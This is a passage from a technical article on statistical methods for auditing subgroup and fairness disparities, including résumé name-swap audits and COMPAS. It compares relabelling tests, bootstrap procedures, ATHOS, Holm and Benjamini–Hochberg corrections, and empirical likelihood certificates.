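If the name has no effect on the model's answers, the real labelling is one of many equally likely ones. The largest real statistic is then equally likely to have any rank among the 2,000, so it is in the top 5% at most 5% of the time. This holds for any number of résumés, without a normal approximation. The test also accounts for overlap, because swapping the labels on one résumé affects every slice that contains it.

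Wang proves that the step-down version controls the FWER exactly for sharp nulls, even if the treatment has large effects in other subgroups. The proof assumes that each subgroup's statistic depends only on that subgroup's members. If an analyst first adjusts the outcomes with a model fitted to all patients, this assumption fails, and the exact guarantee then covers only the case where the treatment has no effect on anyone.

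When patients are independent random draws from a population, the guarantee also covers the slightly weaker null that outcomes have the same distribution with and without the treatment at every combination of baseline characteristics. It doesn't cover the average null. For example, a treatment that doubles the standard deviation of a subgroup's outcomes without changing their average satisfies the average null but violates the other two.

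### One random weight per case

The multiplier bootstrap leaves the labels alone and imitates the variation that a new sample would bring. For the résumé audit, the steps are:

1. For each résumé in a slice, subtract the slice's average paired difference from the résumé's own, and divide by the number of résumés in the slice. This is the résumé's contribution to the slice's sampling error.
2. Draw one random weight for each résumé from a standard normal distribution.
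3. Multiply the résumé's contribution to every slice by that same weight. Add up the results within each slice and divide by the slice's standard error.
4. Record the largest total, repeat many times, and take the value that 5% of the recorded totals exceed.

Each résumé has to have the same weight in every slice it belongs to. If it had a separate weight for each slice, the totals would be independent and the procedure would ignore the overlap.

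Step 1 measures each difference from the slice's average rather than the cell's, so opposite disparities within the slice count as variation. The bootstrap then includes the variance that the standard test in the previous section leaves out. In a trial with two separate groups of patients, each patient's contribution uses their distance from the average of their own treatment group within the subgroup.

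The bootstrap is only approximate, because it treats the slices' averages as normally distributed. Wang bounds the amount by which its error rate can exceed the limit by a constant times

{log⁷(*Mn*) / (*n* × *q*)}^(1/6),

plus a smaller term, where *M* is the number of subgroups, *n* the number of patients and *q* the smallest subgroup's share of the population. The number of subgroups enters only through its logarithm, so in theory a large trial can test an enormous family. But the bound requires log⁷(*Mn*) to be no larger than *n* × *q*, the expected size of the smallest subgroup. For the 221 subgroups of the HIV trial ACTG 175, log⁷(*Mn*) is about 44 million, while the smallest subgroup has 53 members. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect the bootstrap to work eventually, and evidence about real sample sizes has to come from simulations.

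### How relabelling reverses the weights of unequal groups

The trouble with relabelling under an average null already appears with a single slice. Suppose an auditor compares the average scores of two separate groups, with n₁ and n₀ members and variances σ₁² and σ₀². The variance of the difference is

σ₁²/n₁ + σ₀²/n₀.

When she shuffles the labels, both relabelled groups are drawn from the same mixture, and most of the mixture comes from the larger group. The variance of the relabelled difference is approximately

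σ₁²/n₀ + σ₀²/n₁.

Relabelling in effect divides each group's variance by the other group's size when computing the variance of the difference in means. With 800 people whose scores have a standard deviation of 1 and 200 people whose scores have a standard deviation of 2, the true variance of the difference is 0.021, but relabelling gives 0.010. A relabelling test of the raw difference at a one-sided 2.5% level would then have an error rate of about 9%. DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020) describe this failure and a fix in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*. The test is valid for the average null in large samples if the auditor divides the difference by its standard error and recalculates the standard error after every shuffle.

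With yes-or-no outcomes, a single relabelling test can be exactly valid for the average null. *On the Validity of Fisher Randomization Tests under the Weak Null* (Sudijono, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2026) proves this for experiments that assign half the cases to each treatment and for matched pairs, where the test is McNemar's. The paper's average null concerns only the cases in the experiment, so the proof doesn't assume that they were randomly sampled from a population. If the two groups are unequal in size, doubling the one-sided p-value is enough to make the test valid. The paper also shows that with other kinds of outcome, the test can reject too often even in a balanced experiment.

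None of this settles the matter for the largest of several statistics. Dividing by the standard error corrects the variance of each statistic, but the critical value also depends on the correlations between them, and relabelling reverses the weights there too. Let π be the fraction of patients who receive the treatment. For two subgroups with no average effect, let Γ₁ and Γ₀ measure how much their shared members' outcomes vary with and without the treatment, adjusted for the subgroups' sizes. Wang shows that the covariance of the two estimates is proportional to

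Γ₁/π + Γ₀/(1 − π) in reality, and Γ₁/(1 − π) + Γ₀/π after relabelling.

*Gaussian Prepivoting for Finite Population Causal Inference* (Cohen and Fogarty, 2020) describes the same exchange for experiments that measure several outcomes on the same people. Wang's contribution is working out how this exchange affects overlapping subgroups.

### The shared-core example

Wang's example has ten subgroups. Each consists of a core of patients that all ten share and an equally large private part of its own. Two thirds of patients receive the treatment. Every outcome averages zero with or without it, so every average null is true. The treatment does change how much outcomes vary:

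| Standard deviation | Shared core | Private parts |
|---|---|---|
| With treatment | 2 | 0.5 |
| Without treatment | 0.5 | 2 |

The correlation between two subgroups' statistics is the fraction of their variance that comes from the core. In reality, the treated patients' variances have a weight of 1/(2/3) = 1.5 and the untreated patients' a weight of 1/(1/3) = 3. The core's variances are 4 and 0.25, and the core and private part together have a variance of 4.25 under either treatment. The correlation is therefore

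(1.5 × 4 + 3 × 0.25) / (1.5 × 4.25 + 3 × 4.25) = 0.35.

Relabelling swaps the weights:

(3 × 4 + 1.5 × 0.25) / (3 × 4.25 + 1.5 × 4.25) = 0.65.

The relabelled subgroups look more alike than they are. The maximum of ten similar statistics tends to be smaller than the maximum of ten dissimilar ones, so the critical value comes out too low. Wang calculated the error rate that the test approaches in large trials, at a one-sided 2.5% level:

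| Treated : untreated | Subgroups | True correlation | Relabelled correlation | Critical value needed | Critical value used | FWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:2 | 10 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 2.64 | 2.76 | 1.8% |
| 1:1 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 2.5% |
| 2:1 | 10 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 2.76 | 2.64 | 3.5% |
| 3:1 | 10 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 2.78 | 2.59 | 4.2% |
| 3:1 | 50 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 3.24 | 2.93 | 6.4% |

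These are large-sample limits, so adding patients would not correct the error. The direction of the error depends on which group is larger. In the first row, relabelling makes the subgroups look less alike than they are, so the test is too strict.

The problem disappears when there are equal numbers of treated and untreated patients, because swapping equal weights changes nothing. It also disappears if Γ₁ and Γ₀ are proportional across all pairs of subgroups, as when the treatment has no effect or adds the same amount to every outcome. Effects that cancel out can break this proportionality, because a treatment that helps some members of a subgroup and harms others also changes how their outcomes vary.

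The example is built to show the fault, yet with ten subgroups at 2:1 the error rate is only one percentage point too high. The excess is much smaller than for the standard test, where Luschei and Brannath found error rates of 18% to 19%. Cohen and Fogarty also simulated an experiment with 25 outcomes and 20% of people treated. The relabelling test's error rate stayed below the limit at the 5% level but exceeded it at the 25% level.

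### Requiring both methods to reject

Wang's procedure, ATHOS (agreement-based testing of hypotheses in overlapping subgroups), runs a step-down relabelling test and a step-down multiplier bootstrap on the same statistics. It confirms a subgroup only if both reject, so the subgroup's adjusted p-value is the larger of the two tests' adjusted p-values.

ATHOS keeps both guarantees because it rejects a null only when both procedures reject it. For any set of true nulls, its chance of rejecting at least one is therefore no higher than either procedure's alone. If the treatment changes no outcome in those subgroups, relabelling keeps that chance at or below 2.5%, regardless of how the bootstrap performs. If the treatment changes some outcomes but its average effects are zero, the bootstrap keeps the chance near 2.5% in large samples, even when the relabelled correlations are wrong.

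The relabelling guarantee holds only if the shuffles match how the trial assigned treatment. The bootstrap guarantee requires independently sampled patients, simple randomization and large enough subgroups. Neither guarantee applies when effects cancel and subgroups are small.

Confirming a subgroup therefore supports the claim that the treatment changed the outcome of at least one member, with exact error control, and the claim that it helped the subgroup on average, with approximate error control.

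Requiring two rejections can only reduce power, but Wang proves that in large balanced trials the loss disappears for effects near the limit of detection. The two critical values converge, so the procedures almost always reject the same subgroups.

### Prepivoting and the number of combinations

Cohen and Fogarty get both guarantees from one test with a method called *prepivoting*. The auditor first calculates a large-sample p-value for the largest statistic, using the estimated covariance of all the statistics. She then shuffles the labels many times, re-estimating the covariance and recalculating this p-value each time. Her final p-value is the fraction of shuffles that give a large-sample p-value at least as small as the one from the original labels.

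The prepivoted test is still a relabelling test, so it is exact for the sharp null. It also works for the average null in large samples. Each relabelled maximum is judged against the relabelled covariance, so the wrong correlation affects both and cancels, and the relabelled p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The final p-value is then close to the original one, which was already valid in that setting. For one slice, prepivoting gives the same answer as dividing by the standard error.

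The original proof covers only two-sided tests. *Gaussian comparison above the median* (Fogarty, 2026) supplies the missing step for one-sided tests at levels below 50%. The result allows the estimated covariance to be too large, provided it doesn't understate the variance of any weighted sum of the estimates. Cohen and Fogarty had conjectured that a weaker condition would be enough, but Fogarty found a counterexample.

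A prepivoted test rejects or keeps one combination of nulls, for example that none of nine slices has a disparity. To find out which slices have disparities, the auditor needs a procedure for individual nulls. Step-down max-T needs only one test per step because the critical value for a set of slices is at least as high as the critical value for any of its subsets.

Prepivoting doesn't preserve this ordering, because it converts each maximum into a p-value using a distribution specific to that set of slices. The critical values for different sets are all close to the nominal level, and a smaller set can have a stricter critical value than a larger one. Goeman and Solari's proof of error control therefore doesn't apply. Wang knows of no shortcut, so the auditor has to use closed testing and test every combination of slices. That is feasible for nine slices, but the 221 subgroups of the HIV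 trial have 2²²¹ − 1 combinations, or about 3 × 10⁶⁶. ATHOS needs two step-down procedures however many subgroups there are.

Prepivoting doesn't guarantee error control in small samples under the average null either. In one of Cohen and Fogarty's simulations, a prepivoted test that combined 25 outcomes into a single statistic had a nominal error rate of 5%. Its actual error rate was 11.7% with 300 people and 0.3% with 5,000.

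### Error rates in simulated trials

Wang compared these procedures in simulated trials at a one-sided 2.5% level. Holm's procedure appears twice, because its guarantee is only as good as the p-values it receives. One version uses Welch's *t*-test, a standard approximate comparison of two averages. The other uses exact p-values, which are available for yes-or-no outcomes. The table gives the percentage of trials with at least one false finding:

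| Simulated trials | Relabelling | Bootstrap | ATHOS | Holm, approximate | Holm, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect, 200 patients, 2:1 | 2.6 | 40.5 | 2.6 | 12.2 | 0.1 |
| No effect, 2,000 patients, 2:1 | 2.4 | 6.2 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Crossover effect, 500 patients, 2:1 | 2.1 | 22.4 | 2.1 | 10.6 | 0.3 |
| Shared core, numeric outcome, 2,000 patients, 2:1 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 2.6 | – |
| Shared core, yes-or-no outcome, 500 patients, 3:1 | 4.1 | 7.1 | 4.1 | 5.5 | 1.1 |

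The first row has 1,497 subgroups, some with only five patients in one treatment group. Testing so many subgroups puts the critical value far out in the tail of the distribution, where a normal or *t* approximation based on five yes-or-no outcomes is very poor. When only the outcome type was changed, from yes-or-no to numeric, the bootstrap's error rate was 17.4% and approximate Holm's was 2.4%. Across all 21 settings with no treatment effect, ATHOS averaged 2.3%.

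In the crossover experiment, the treatment raises the chance of a good outcome by 25 percentage points for 30% of patients and lowers it by about 11 points for the rest. These effects cancel in every subgroup defined without the characteristic that separates the two kinds of patient. Relabelling alone did well here, with an error rate of at most 2.9% in the four versions Wang ran. The high error rates for the bootstrap and approximate Holm came mostly from small subgroups, and these rates had fallen to 6.3% and 3.6% by 2,000 patients. So cancellation alone doesn't make a relabelling test unreliable if its standard errors are right.

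The shared-core rows show relabelling failing as the theory predicts. With a numeric outcome and 2,000 patients, the bootstrap was accurate enough to bring ATHOS's error rate down to 3.1%, which is within simulation error of the 2.5% level. With a yes-or-no outcome, ATHOS exceeded that level, with error rates of 4.1% at 3:1, where each subgroup had only about 23 untreated patients, and 3.3% at 2:1. In both cases, relabelling did not guarantee error control because only the averages were zero, and the subgroups were too small for the bootstrap to correct its errors.

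Holm's procedure with exact p-values stayed below 2.5% throughout, including when effects cancelled, because the average of a yes-or-no outcome determines its whole distribution. If 40% of treated and 40% of untreated members of a subgroup recover, the two groups are random samples from the same distribution, regardless of how many patients the treatment helped or harmed. An exact comparison of two proportions is therefore valid for the average null, provided the trial samples patients independently and fixes its subgroups in advance.

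The tradeoff is lower power. In the simulations with yes-or-no outcomes and 2,000 patients, exact Holm made 22% to 51% fewer true confirmations than ATHOS. In one of these simulations, ATHOS found the subgroup with a real effect in 86% of trials, approximate Holm in 84% and exact Holm in 81%. The gap grew when subgroups overlapped heavily. With 50 such subgroups, the rates were 50%, 33% and 27%, in the same order.

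### Results from the HIV trial

In the ACTG 175 data, Wang compared two drug combinations with zidovudine alone, using the change in patients' CD4 counts (a measure of immune function) after about 20 weeks. For zidovudine plus didanosine, ATHOS confirmed a benefit in 188 of 221 subgroups and approximate Holm in 179. For zidovudine plus zalcitabine, which had half the overall effect, the counts were 73 and 62 of 223. With ten other sets of random draws, ATHOS confirmed 187 to 195 subgroups in the first comparison and 68 to 76 in the second, always more than Holm.

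This gain is modest, and it provides little evidence about the reversed weights because the trial assigned equal numbers to each treatment. Relabelling alone confirmed the same subgroups as ATHOS. Wang's only trial with clearly unequal groups was JOBS II, which assigned job seekers to a workshop or a booklet at about 2.3 to 1. The critical value there was 3.63 for relabelling and 3.47 for the bootstrap, but Wang traced the difference to skewed outcomes rather than to correlations. The evidence for the reversed-weight problem therefore consists of a proof and simulations, with no example yet from real data.

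Confirming an effect in one subgroup but not in another doesn't show that the effect differs between them. In the HIV trial, ATHOS confirmed a benefit of zidovudine plus zalcitabine in patients under 40 but not in older patients, yet a direct test of the difference between the two age groups gave a p-value of 0.17. Similarly, an audit that flags software jobs but not nursing jobs hasn't shown that the model treats the two differently.

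### Name-swap audits and comparisons of real groups

Wang, Cohen and Fogarty all studied experiments, so the applications to audits that follow are inferences from their results.

Relabelling works well for name-swap audits, which submit every résumé under both names and so always have two groups of equal size. Swapping a résumé's labels reverses the sign of its paired difference but doesn't change the square. Under the average null, the squared differences of shared résumés determine the correlation between slices, so relabelling gives the right correlations in large random samples, even when disparities cancel. For yes-or-no callbacks, relabelling is also exact for the cell-wise null, because any difference in a cell without a disparity is equally likely to go in either direction.

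If the cell counts are fixed in advance and match the population's shares, swapping labels overstates the covariance, just as the raw paired differences overstate the standard error. Fogarty's result implies that the test is then conservative.

The relabelling test's exactness under the sharp null matters only if the model's answers are partly random. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, one résumé that gets different answers under two group labels refutes the sharp null, so no test is needed.

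Some audits send each résumé under only one name, for instance to avoid making employers suspicious. That is a two-group experiment, and the auditor can prevent the reversed weights by using each name equally often. If the outcome is a callback and she picks each name by tossing a fair coin, every slice is a balanced experiment of a kind that Sudijono and colleagues cover. She can then control the FWER for average nulls at any sample size by applying Holm's procedure to their exact p-values.

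When an audit compares people's actual groups, as the COMPAS audit does with defendants' race and age, nobody has assigned those groups at random. Shuffling the labels therefore tests whether the groups have the same distribution of everything in the data, both the features the model uses and the outcomes. DiCiccio and colleagues point out that such a test can reject because the groups' features differ, even if the model is fair by the chosen measure. They add that open-source fairness packages include permutation tests that aren't valid for their stated use.

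The reversed weights matter most when groups are very unequal in size, as real groups often are. Suppose the shared-core example compared a majority and a minority group at 9 to 1, with the majority in place of the treated patients. The true correlation between slices would be 0.15, but relabelling would give 0.85. If the variances were swapped, relabelling would be too strict rather than too lenient. An auditor seldom knows in advance which case applies.

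If an auditor shuffles whole demographic profiles across all cases, keeping each person's race and gender together, a slice's relabelled statistic includes outcomes from people outside the slice, some of whom may face a real disparity. The proof of strong control then fails, and the exact guarantee covers only a model with no disparities.

The multiplier bootstrap requires independent cases from the population of interest but not random assignment, so it is the better basis for comparing real groups when every group is large. With small groups and yes-or-no outcomes, Holm's procedure with exact p-values is safer. Neither method can show whether group membership caused the disparity.

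## Audit methods that limit false flags and false certificates

The tests described so far detect disparities, but an auditor may also need evidence that a disparity is small, for instance before a court adopts a model. Cherian and Candès use the bootstrap to *flag* slices whose disparity exceeds a tolerance and to *certify* slices whose disparity lies within it. With a tolerance of 5 points, the null hypothesis for a flag is that the disparity is at most 5 points, and the null hypothesis for a certificate is that it is at least 5 points. A slice with too little data is neither flagged nor certified.

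These methods measure each slice's disparity against a target, which may itself be estimated from the same data. The auditor needs the model's outputs on cases that its developers didn't use for training, but not access to the model itself.

### Resampling the whole audit dataset

The basic method puts a confidence bound on every slice's disparity at once. Let *f* be the fraction of the dataset's *n* cases that fall in a slice.

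1. Draw *n* cases from the dataset at random with replacement, keeping each case's attributes and outcome together.
2. Recalculate the target, the size of every slice and its disparity.
3. For each slice, take the new disparity minus the original one. Multiply it by the slice's original fraction *f* and by its fraction in the new sample. Record the largest result.
4. Repeat many times (500 in their experiments), and let *t* be the value that only 5% of the recorded results exceed.

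The lower bound for a slice is its estimated disparity minus *t*/*f*². In large samples, the probability that all the bounds hold at once approaches exactly 95%, so the auditor can search through them and report any she chooses. In one example, Cherian and Candès bounded how often a method's predicted ranges contained the true value in each of 1,275 overlapping intervals of its input. The ranges were designed to contain it 90% of the time. With 95% confidence, they contained it at least 80.2% of the time in every interval of length 1.

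The multiplication in step 3 keeps small slices from dominating the maximum. Averages over a handful of cases vary widely, and the bootstrap can't reliably estimate the distribution of a maximum dominated by them. But the multiplication also makes the margin proportional to 1/*f*², so a slice with 5% of the cases gets a margin 100 times as wide as a slice with 50%, although its standard error is only about three times as large.

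Cherian and Candès therefore rescale the results before taking the maximum. They divide each one by a standard deviation and by *f*^(3/2), which makes the margin proportional to 1/√*f*, like an ordinary standard error. They set a cutoff at 1% of the cases and, for smaller slices, divide using the cutoff in place of *f*. A slice with 0.25% of the cases then has a margin eight times as wide as the 1/√*f* rule would give. Rescaling makes the bounds slightly looser for the largest slices but usable for many more of the small ones.

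### Certificates and their error rate

A simpler version of the method gives only a yes or no on whether each disparity is within a tolerance chosen in advance. In large samples, it controls the family-wise error rate across all the certificates. To certify that a disparity is below 5 points in either direction, the auditor has to reject both "at least +5" and "at most −5". For one slice, she can test each at the full significance level, because the true disparity can't satisfy both.

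With many slices, this shortcut can exceed the nominal error rate when disparities have opposite signs. If one slice is above +5 and an overlapping slice is below −5, each of the two sets of one-sided tests can produce a false certificate. The excess error is small unless the slices overlap heavily. An auditor can avoid it by using two-sided bounds, which Cherian and Candès calculate from the largest absolute error.

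They checked the error rates in simulations with a nominal level of 10% and 200 trials per setting. The table gives the percentage of trials with at least one false certificate or, in the last row, at least one wrong bound:

| Simulation | 100 cases | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every slice almost exactly at the tolerance | 14.5 | 14.5 | 17.0 | 12.5 | 9.5 |
| Error varies between cases, tolerance 0.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.0 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
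| Error varies between cases, tolerance 0.4 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Coverage of predicted ranges | 8.1 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Rescaled bounds, error varies between cases | 16.0 | 19.0 | 15.5 | 11.5 | 12.0 |

The first row is the hardest case for certificates, since every certificate is false and every slice is close to qualifying for one. Its error rate doesn't fall steadily. With 200 trials and a true rate of 10%, the standard deviation would be about 2 points, so the 17% at 400 cases is too high to be chance. At 200 cases, the rescaled bounds had almost twice the nominal error rate, although Cherian and Candès describe the gap between nominal and actual coverage as minimal even in small samples. An auditor with a few hundred cases should treat the guarantee as approximate.

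### Flags and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

To flag slices, Cherian and Candès calculate a p-value for each slice, using a bootstrap standard error, and then apply the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*, which limits the FDR. The auditor sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th p-value is at most *k*α/*m*, and flags the slices with the *k* smallest p-values.

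In the nine-slice résumé audit that illustrated Holm's procedure, the fourth-smallest p-value, for Black men, was 2.0%. This exceeded Holm's limit of 0.83%, so the procedure stopped after three flags. At an FDR level of 5%, the Benjamini–Hochberg limit is 4 × 5%/9 = 2.2%, so that procedure also flags Black men. At 10%, the level that Cherian and Candès use, it flags six slices, the same six that an uncorrected audit flags at the 5% level.

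They accept the weaker guarantee partly because a false certificate does more harm than a false flag. They also expect most slices to be within the tolerance, so they want an error rate that depends on how many flags the auditor issues rather than on how many slices she tests.

When groups overlap, one disparity can produce several correct flags, so an FDR limit allows more false ones. If a model has a disparity in one cell, it affects the four of the nine slices that contain that cell. An auditor who flags all four and one unaffected slice has a false proportion of 20%, although only one of the two problems she has reported is real. Cherian and Candès write that an FDR of 10% implies that about 90% of the flagged groups have a real disparity above the tolerance. That is too strong for any particular audit, because the FDR is an average over repeated audits and counts those with no flags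 as having no errors.

A test of the flags used California census data and models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. It consisted of 1,000 simulated audits of 89 groups at each sample size, with a nominal false discovery rate (FDR) of 10%. The actual FDR was at most 4.5% when groups were compared with a fixed error rate and at most 0.5% when they were compared with the population average. The test was easy because most groups without a true disparity were well within the tolerance and so were unlikely to be flagged.

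### The COMPAS audit

Cherian and Candès audited COMPAS data on 6,781 defendants, grouped by combinations of race, sex and age. With the false discovery rate limited to 10%, they flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25 for a false positive rate more than 5 percentage points above average.

Earlier analyses focused on the gap between Black and White defendants. In this audit, the disparity among Black defendants appeared mainly in the younger ones.

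Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, had argued that a fairer measure was *positive predictive value*, the proportion of people rated high-risk who go on to reoffend. By this measure, the audit flagged three groups as more than 5 points below average: women, women under 25, and White women under 25. Each group contains the next, so the flags alone don't show whether they reflect one disparity among young White women or a broader one among women.

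Cherian and Candès also compared the 2,525 Black and White defendants with high-risk ratings. With 90% confidence, the predictive value was at least 1.87 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for White defendants. This bound covers one comparison, so it includes no correction for multiple tests. The result supports Northpointe's claim that a high-risk rating was no less accurate for Black defendants on average, and it is compatible with Black defendants' higher false positive rate.

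The version published in 2024 has the same results as the 2023 preprint and adds running times, which are under a second for each COMPAS audit on a laptop. Both versions give the number of race, sex and age groups as 58 in one place and 48 in another.

### Certificates when disparities cancel

Resampling whole cases also redraws the number of cases in each cell, so the bootstrap includes the variance that the standard test omits when disparities cancel. This makes the bootstrap valid for testing average nulls in large samples.

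One of the simulations happens to confirm this. In the second row of the table, the model's squared error grows steadily from 0 to 1 across the input range, and the tolerance is 0.5. In an interval centred on the middle of the range, half of the cases are below the tolerance and half are above, and their deviations cancel exactly to give an average error of 0.5. These intervals don't qualify for a certificate. The rate of false certificates stayed between 6.5% and 10.5%.

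But a correct certificate for a slice gives no information about its cells. In the earlier example, the firm's model calls back Black-named copies 20 points more often for nursing jobs and 10 points less often for software jobs, and the average disparity is zero. An auditor who tests this one slice with a tolerance of 5 points has about a 53% chance of certifying it with 300 résumés, and about 99% with 1,000. The certificate would be correct in either case, and collecting more data makes the auditor more likely to issue it, even though every applicant in the slice belongs to a cell with a disparity of at least 10 points.

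The certificate also applies only to the current mix of applicants. Cherian and Candès extend their bounds from slices to reweighted populations, which could help an auditor cover other mixes. If nursing's share might range from a quarter to a half, the slice's disparity would range from −2.5 to +5 points, and she could try to bound it over that whole range. If she allows every possible mix, the worst one consists entirely of the worst cell, so she would have to audit each cell.

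### When the averages of overlapping slices are negatively correlated

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the FDR when the tests are independent. Benjamini and Yekutieli showed in 2001 that it also does so under a kind of positive dependence, which roughly means that a higher statistic for a true null never makes high values of the other statistics less likely. For one-sided tests with approximately normal statistics, this condition holds if no true null's statistic is negatively correlated with any other statistic.

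Cherian and Candès prove that overlapping slices meet this condition when outcomes are yes or no and the target is a known number. Let *a* and *b* be the averages of two slices, and code each outcome Y as 1 or 0. The covariance of the two estimated averages is a positive constant times

the average of (Y − *a*) × (Y − *b*) over the cases in both slices.

An outcome of 1 can't be below either average, and an outcome of 0 can't be above either. The two factors therefore never have opposite signs, so the covariance can't be negative.

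Numeric scores have no such protection. If the shared cases have mean *m* and variance *v*, the average product is

*v* + (*m* − *a*) × (*m* − *b*).

This is negative when *m* lies between *a* and *b* and *v* is small enough. Suppose three equally common cells have disparities of −2, 0 and +2, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each. One slice combines the first two cells and averages −1, and the other combines the last two and averages +1. The shared cell contributes 0.25 − 1 = −0.75, and the correlation between the slices' estimates is −0.3. A sample with too many cases from the shared cell raises the first slice's average and lowers the second's.

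The condition fails only when the slices have different averages. If disparities cancel in both slices, then *a* = *b* = 0 and the expression becomes *v* + *m*², which can't be negative, so cancellation alone doesn't cause this problem.

The paired differences in a name audit take the values −1, 0 and +1, so the proof for yes-or-no outcomes doesn't cover them. A violation would still require extreme disparities. If the model treats the two copies differently in 15% of the shared pairs, with no average disparity across those pairs, then *v* is 0.15 and the two slices would need average disparities of about −39 and +39 points.

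A more common problem is that the target is estimated from the same data. When women and men are each compared with the average over everyone, as in the first section, the two disparities have a correlation of −1 even for yes-or-no outcomes. The COMPAS flags used an overall average, so the proof doesn't apply to them. Cherian and Candès expect the procedure to work anyway, because researchers have found it hard to produce large violations with approximately normal statistics. They also have no proof for two-sided tests, where the null hypothesis is that the disparity is within a tolerance in both directions.

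An auditor who wants a guarantee under any dependence can use Benjamini and Yekutieli's stricter version, which divides α by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*. For 48 groups, this lowers a 10% level to about 2.2%. Holm's procedure also works under any dependence, and it controls the FWER as well as the false discovery rate.

### An audit method without resampling

Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, replace the bootstrap with a calculation on the original data. *Empirical likelihood* gives each case a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. To test whether the disparities have some hypothesized values, the auditor looks for weights as close as possible to 1/*n* that make the weighted disparities equal those values. The test statistic is

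−2 × Σ log(*n* × weight of case *i*).

The further the weights have to move from equality, the stronger the evidence against the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true and the target is known, the statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per slice. A faster version measures the weights' distance from equality by squared differences, which gives an explicit formula. Both versions use the total variance of outcomes in a slice, including differences between its cells, so cancellation doesn't invalidate them in large samples.

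To flag groups, Tang and colleagues calculate a p-value for each one and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Their theorem on the false discovery rate (FDR) assumes a known target and groups that don't overlap, so it covers fewer audits than Cherian and Candès's result, which allows any overlap for yes-or-no outcomes. Their FDR simulation also uses only two separate groups, so it doesn't show how the procedure performs when groups overlap.

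Tang and colleagues compared their empirical likelihood confidence regions with Cherian and Candès's basic bootstrap in simulations with 2, 5 or 10 separate groups and 2,000 to 8,000 cases. At a nominal 95%, coverage was 93.7% to 95.5% for empirical likelihood and 89.4% to 93.3% for the bootstrap. This comparison may be unfair to the bootstrap. With two groups, its coverage was close to 90% at every sample size, whereas an error caused by small samples should shrink as the sample grows. The bootstrap algorithm they cite produces one-sided bounds, and using its 95% critical value in both directions would give about 90% coverage.

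The methods differ greatly in speed, but the difference seldom matters. With ten groups and 4,000 cases, simulating 2,000 audits took about 50 minutes with the bootstrap, 28 minutes with ordinary empirical likelihood and just over 2 seconds with the faster version. Even the bootstrap therefore took only about 1.5 seconds per audit.

A more serious problem is that the statistic does not generally have a chi-square distribution when the auditor has to estimate the target, although Tang and colleagues state that it still does. For example, if the only group is everyone and the target is the average over everyone, the estimated disparity is zero in every sample, so the statistic is always zero. Their proof neglects the error in the estimated target, although that error is about as large as the error in the group's average.

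When the target comes from a separate reference group, ignoring the error in estimating it makes the intervals too narrow. One reported 95% interval for the difference in COMPAS's predictive value between Black and White defendants is 1.8 to 5.8 points, a margin of 2 points, based on 2,174 people. If about 60% of these people reoffended, the margin should be at least 4 points, however the people are split between the two groups. Cherian and Candès avoid this mistake by recalculating the target in every resample.

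The same analysis may show cancellation in real data. The estimated predictive value was higher for Black defendants as a whole, and for Black men, than for White defendants, but it was lower for Black women. Although the interval for Black women's difference from White defendants excluded zero, it is probably also too narrow, so the reversal is worth investigating but not yet established.

### Certifying that every slice is within tolerance

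Tang and colleagues use "certify" differently from Cherian and Candès. Their procedure certifies a model as fair if a test doesn't reject the null that every group has a disparity of zero, so an auditor can make a certificate more likely by collecting less data. Suppose a model disfavours Black-named copies by 6 points and treats the two copies differently in 15% of pairs. With 20 résumés, a two-sided 5% test would miss the disparity, and so certify the model, about 89% of the time. Under Cherian and Candès's null, the auditor must instead show that the disparity is small enough, and 20 résumés are far too few to establish that it is below 5 points.

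Cherian and Candès make a similar mistake when they write that their COMPAS intervals "validate" Northpointe's claims of equal predictive value for several Black subgroups. An interval that includes zero is compatible with parity, but it supports a claim of approximate parity only if the whole interval lies within a stated tolerance.

A regulator may want a single claim that *every* slice is within tolerance. The null is then that at least one slice is not. To reject it, the auditor has to test each slice separately and reject the null of an excessive disparity every time, but she can run each test at the full 5% level. If the claim is false, some slice has an excessive disparity, and she can make the claim only by wrongly rejecting that slice's null, which happens at most 5% of the time. This holds for any number of slices and any dependence between them.

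An auditor doesn't need a correction to make the single claim that every slice is within the tolerance. Every test must succeed before she can make it, so additional slices can only make a false claim less likely. If any test fails, she can't simply certify the slices that passed at 5% instead. Separate certificates need a procedure such as Holm's, because each slice outside the tolerance is another chance to issue a false certificate.

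Cancellation can still mislead the auditor if "every slice" leaves out the cells. In the earlier table with disparities of +6 and −4 points, the disparity is within a 5-point tolerance for both genders, both job types and the whole set of résumés, but exceeds it in two of the four cells.

Including the cells removes this gap and simplifies the audit. If all four cells are within 5 points of parity, all nine slices are too, so the auditor needs to test only the cells. However, these four tests have the least data. With 200 or 300 résumés per cell and different answers in 15% of pairs, a model with no disparities would pass all four tests only about 0.4% of the time. To raise that to 80%, the auditor would need about 765 résumés in each cell.

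## Finding disparities that slice averages hide

Controlling false findings does not reveal disparities that cancel out within a slice. If a slice's disparities average to zero, a valid 5% test rejects the null hypothesis of zero average disparity in about 5% of audits, however much data the auditor collects.

In the earlier example, the slice of Black women applicants has a disparity of +20 points in nursing (a third of applicants) and −10 points in software. Suppose the model gives the two copies different answers in 30% of pairs in each job. In nursing it calls back only the Black-named copy in 25% of pairs and only the White-named copy in 5%. In software the figures are 10% and 20%.

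The standard error of the slice's estimate is √(0.30/*n*), or 3.2 points with 300 résumés and 0.32 points with 30,000. The estimate approaches zero at the same rate, so adding résumés doesn't increase the test's power. With 30,000 résumés, the nursing disparity would be 39 standard errors from zero, but the slice's test would still reject only about one time in twenty.

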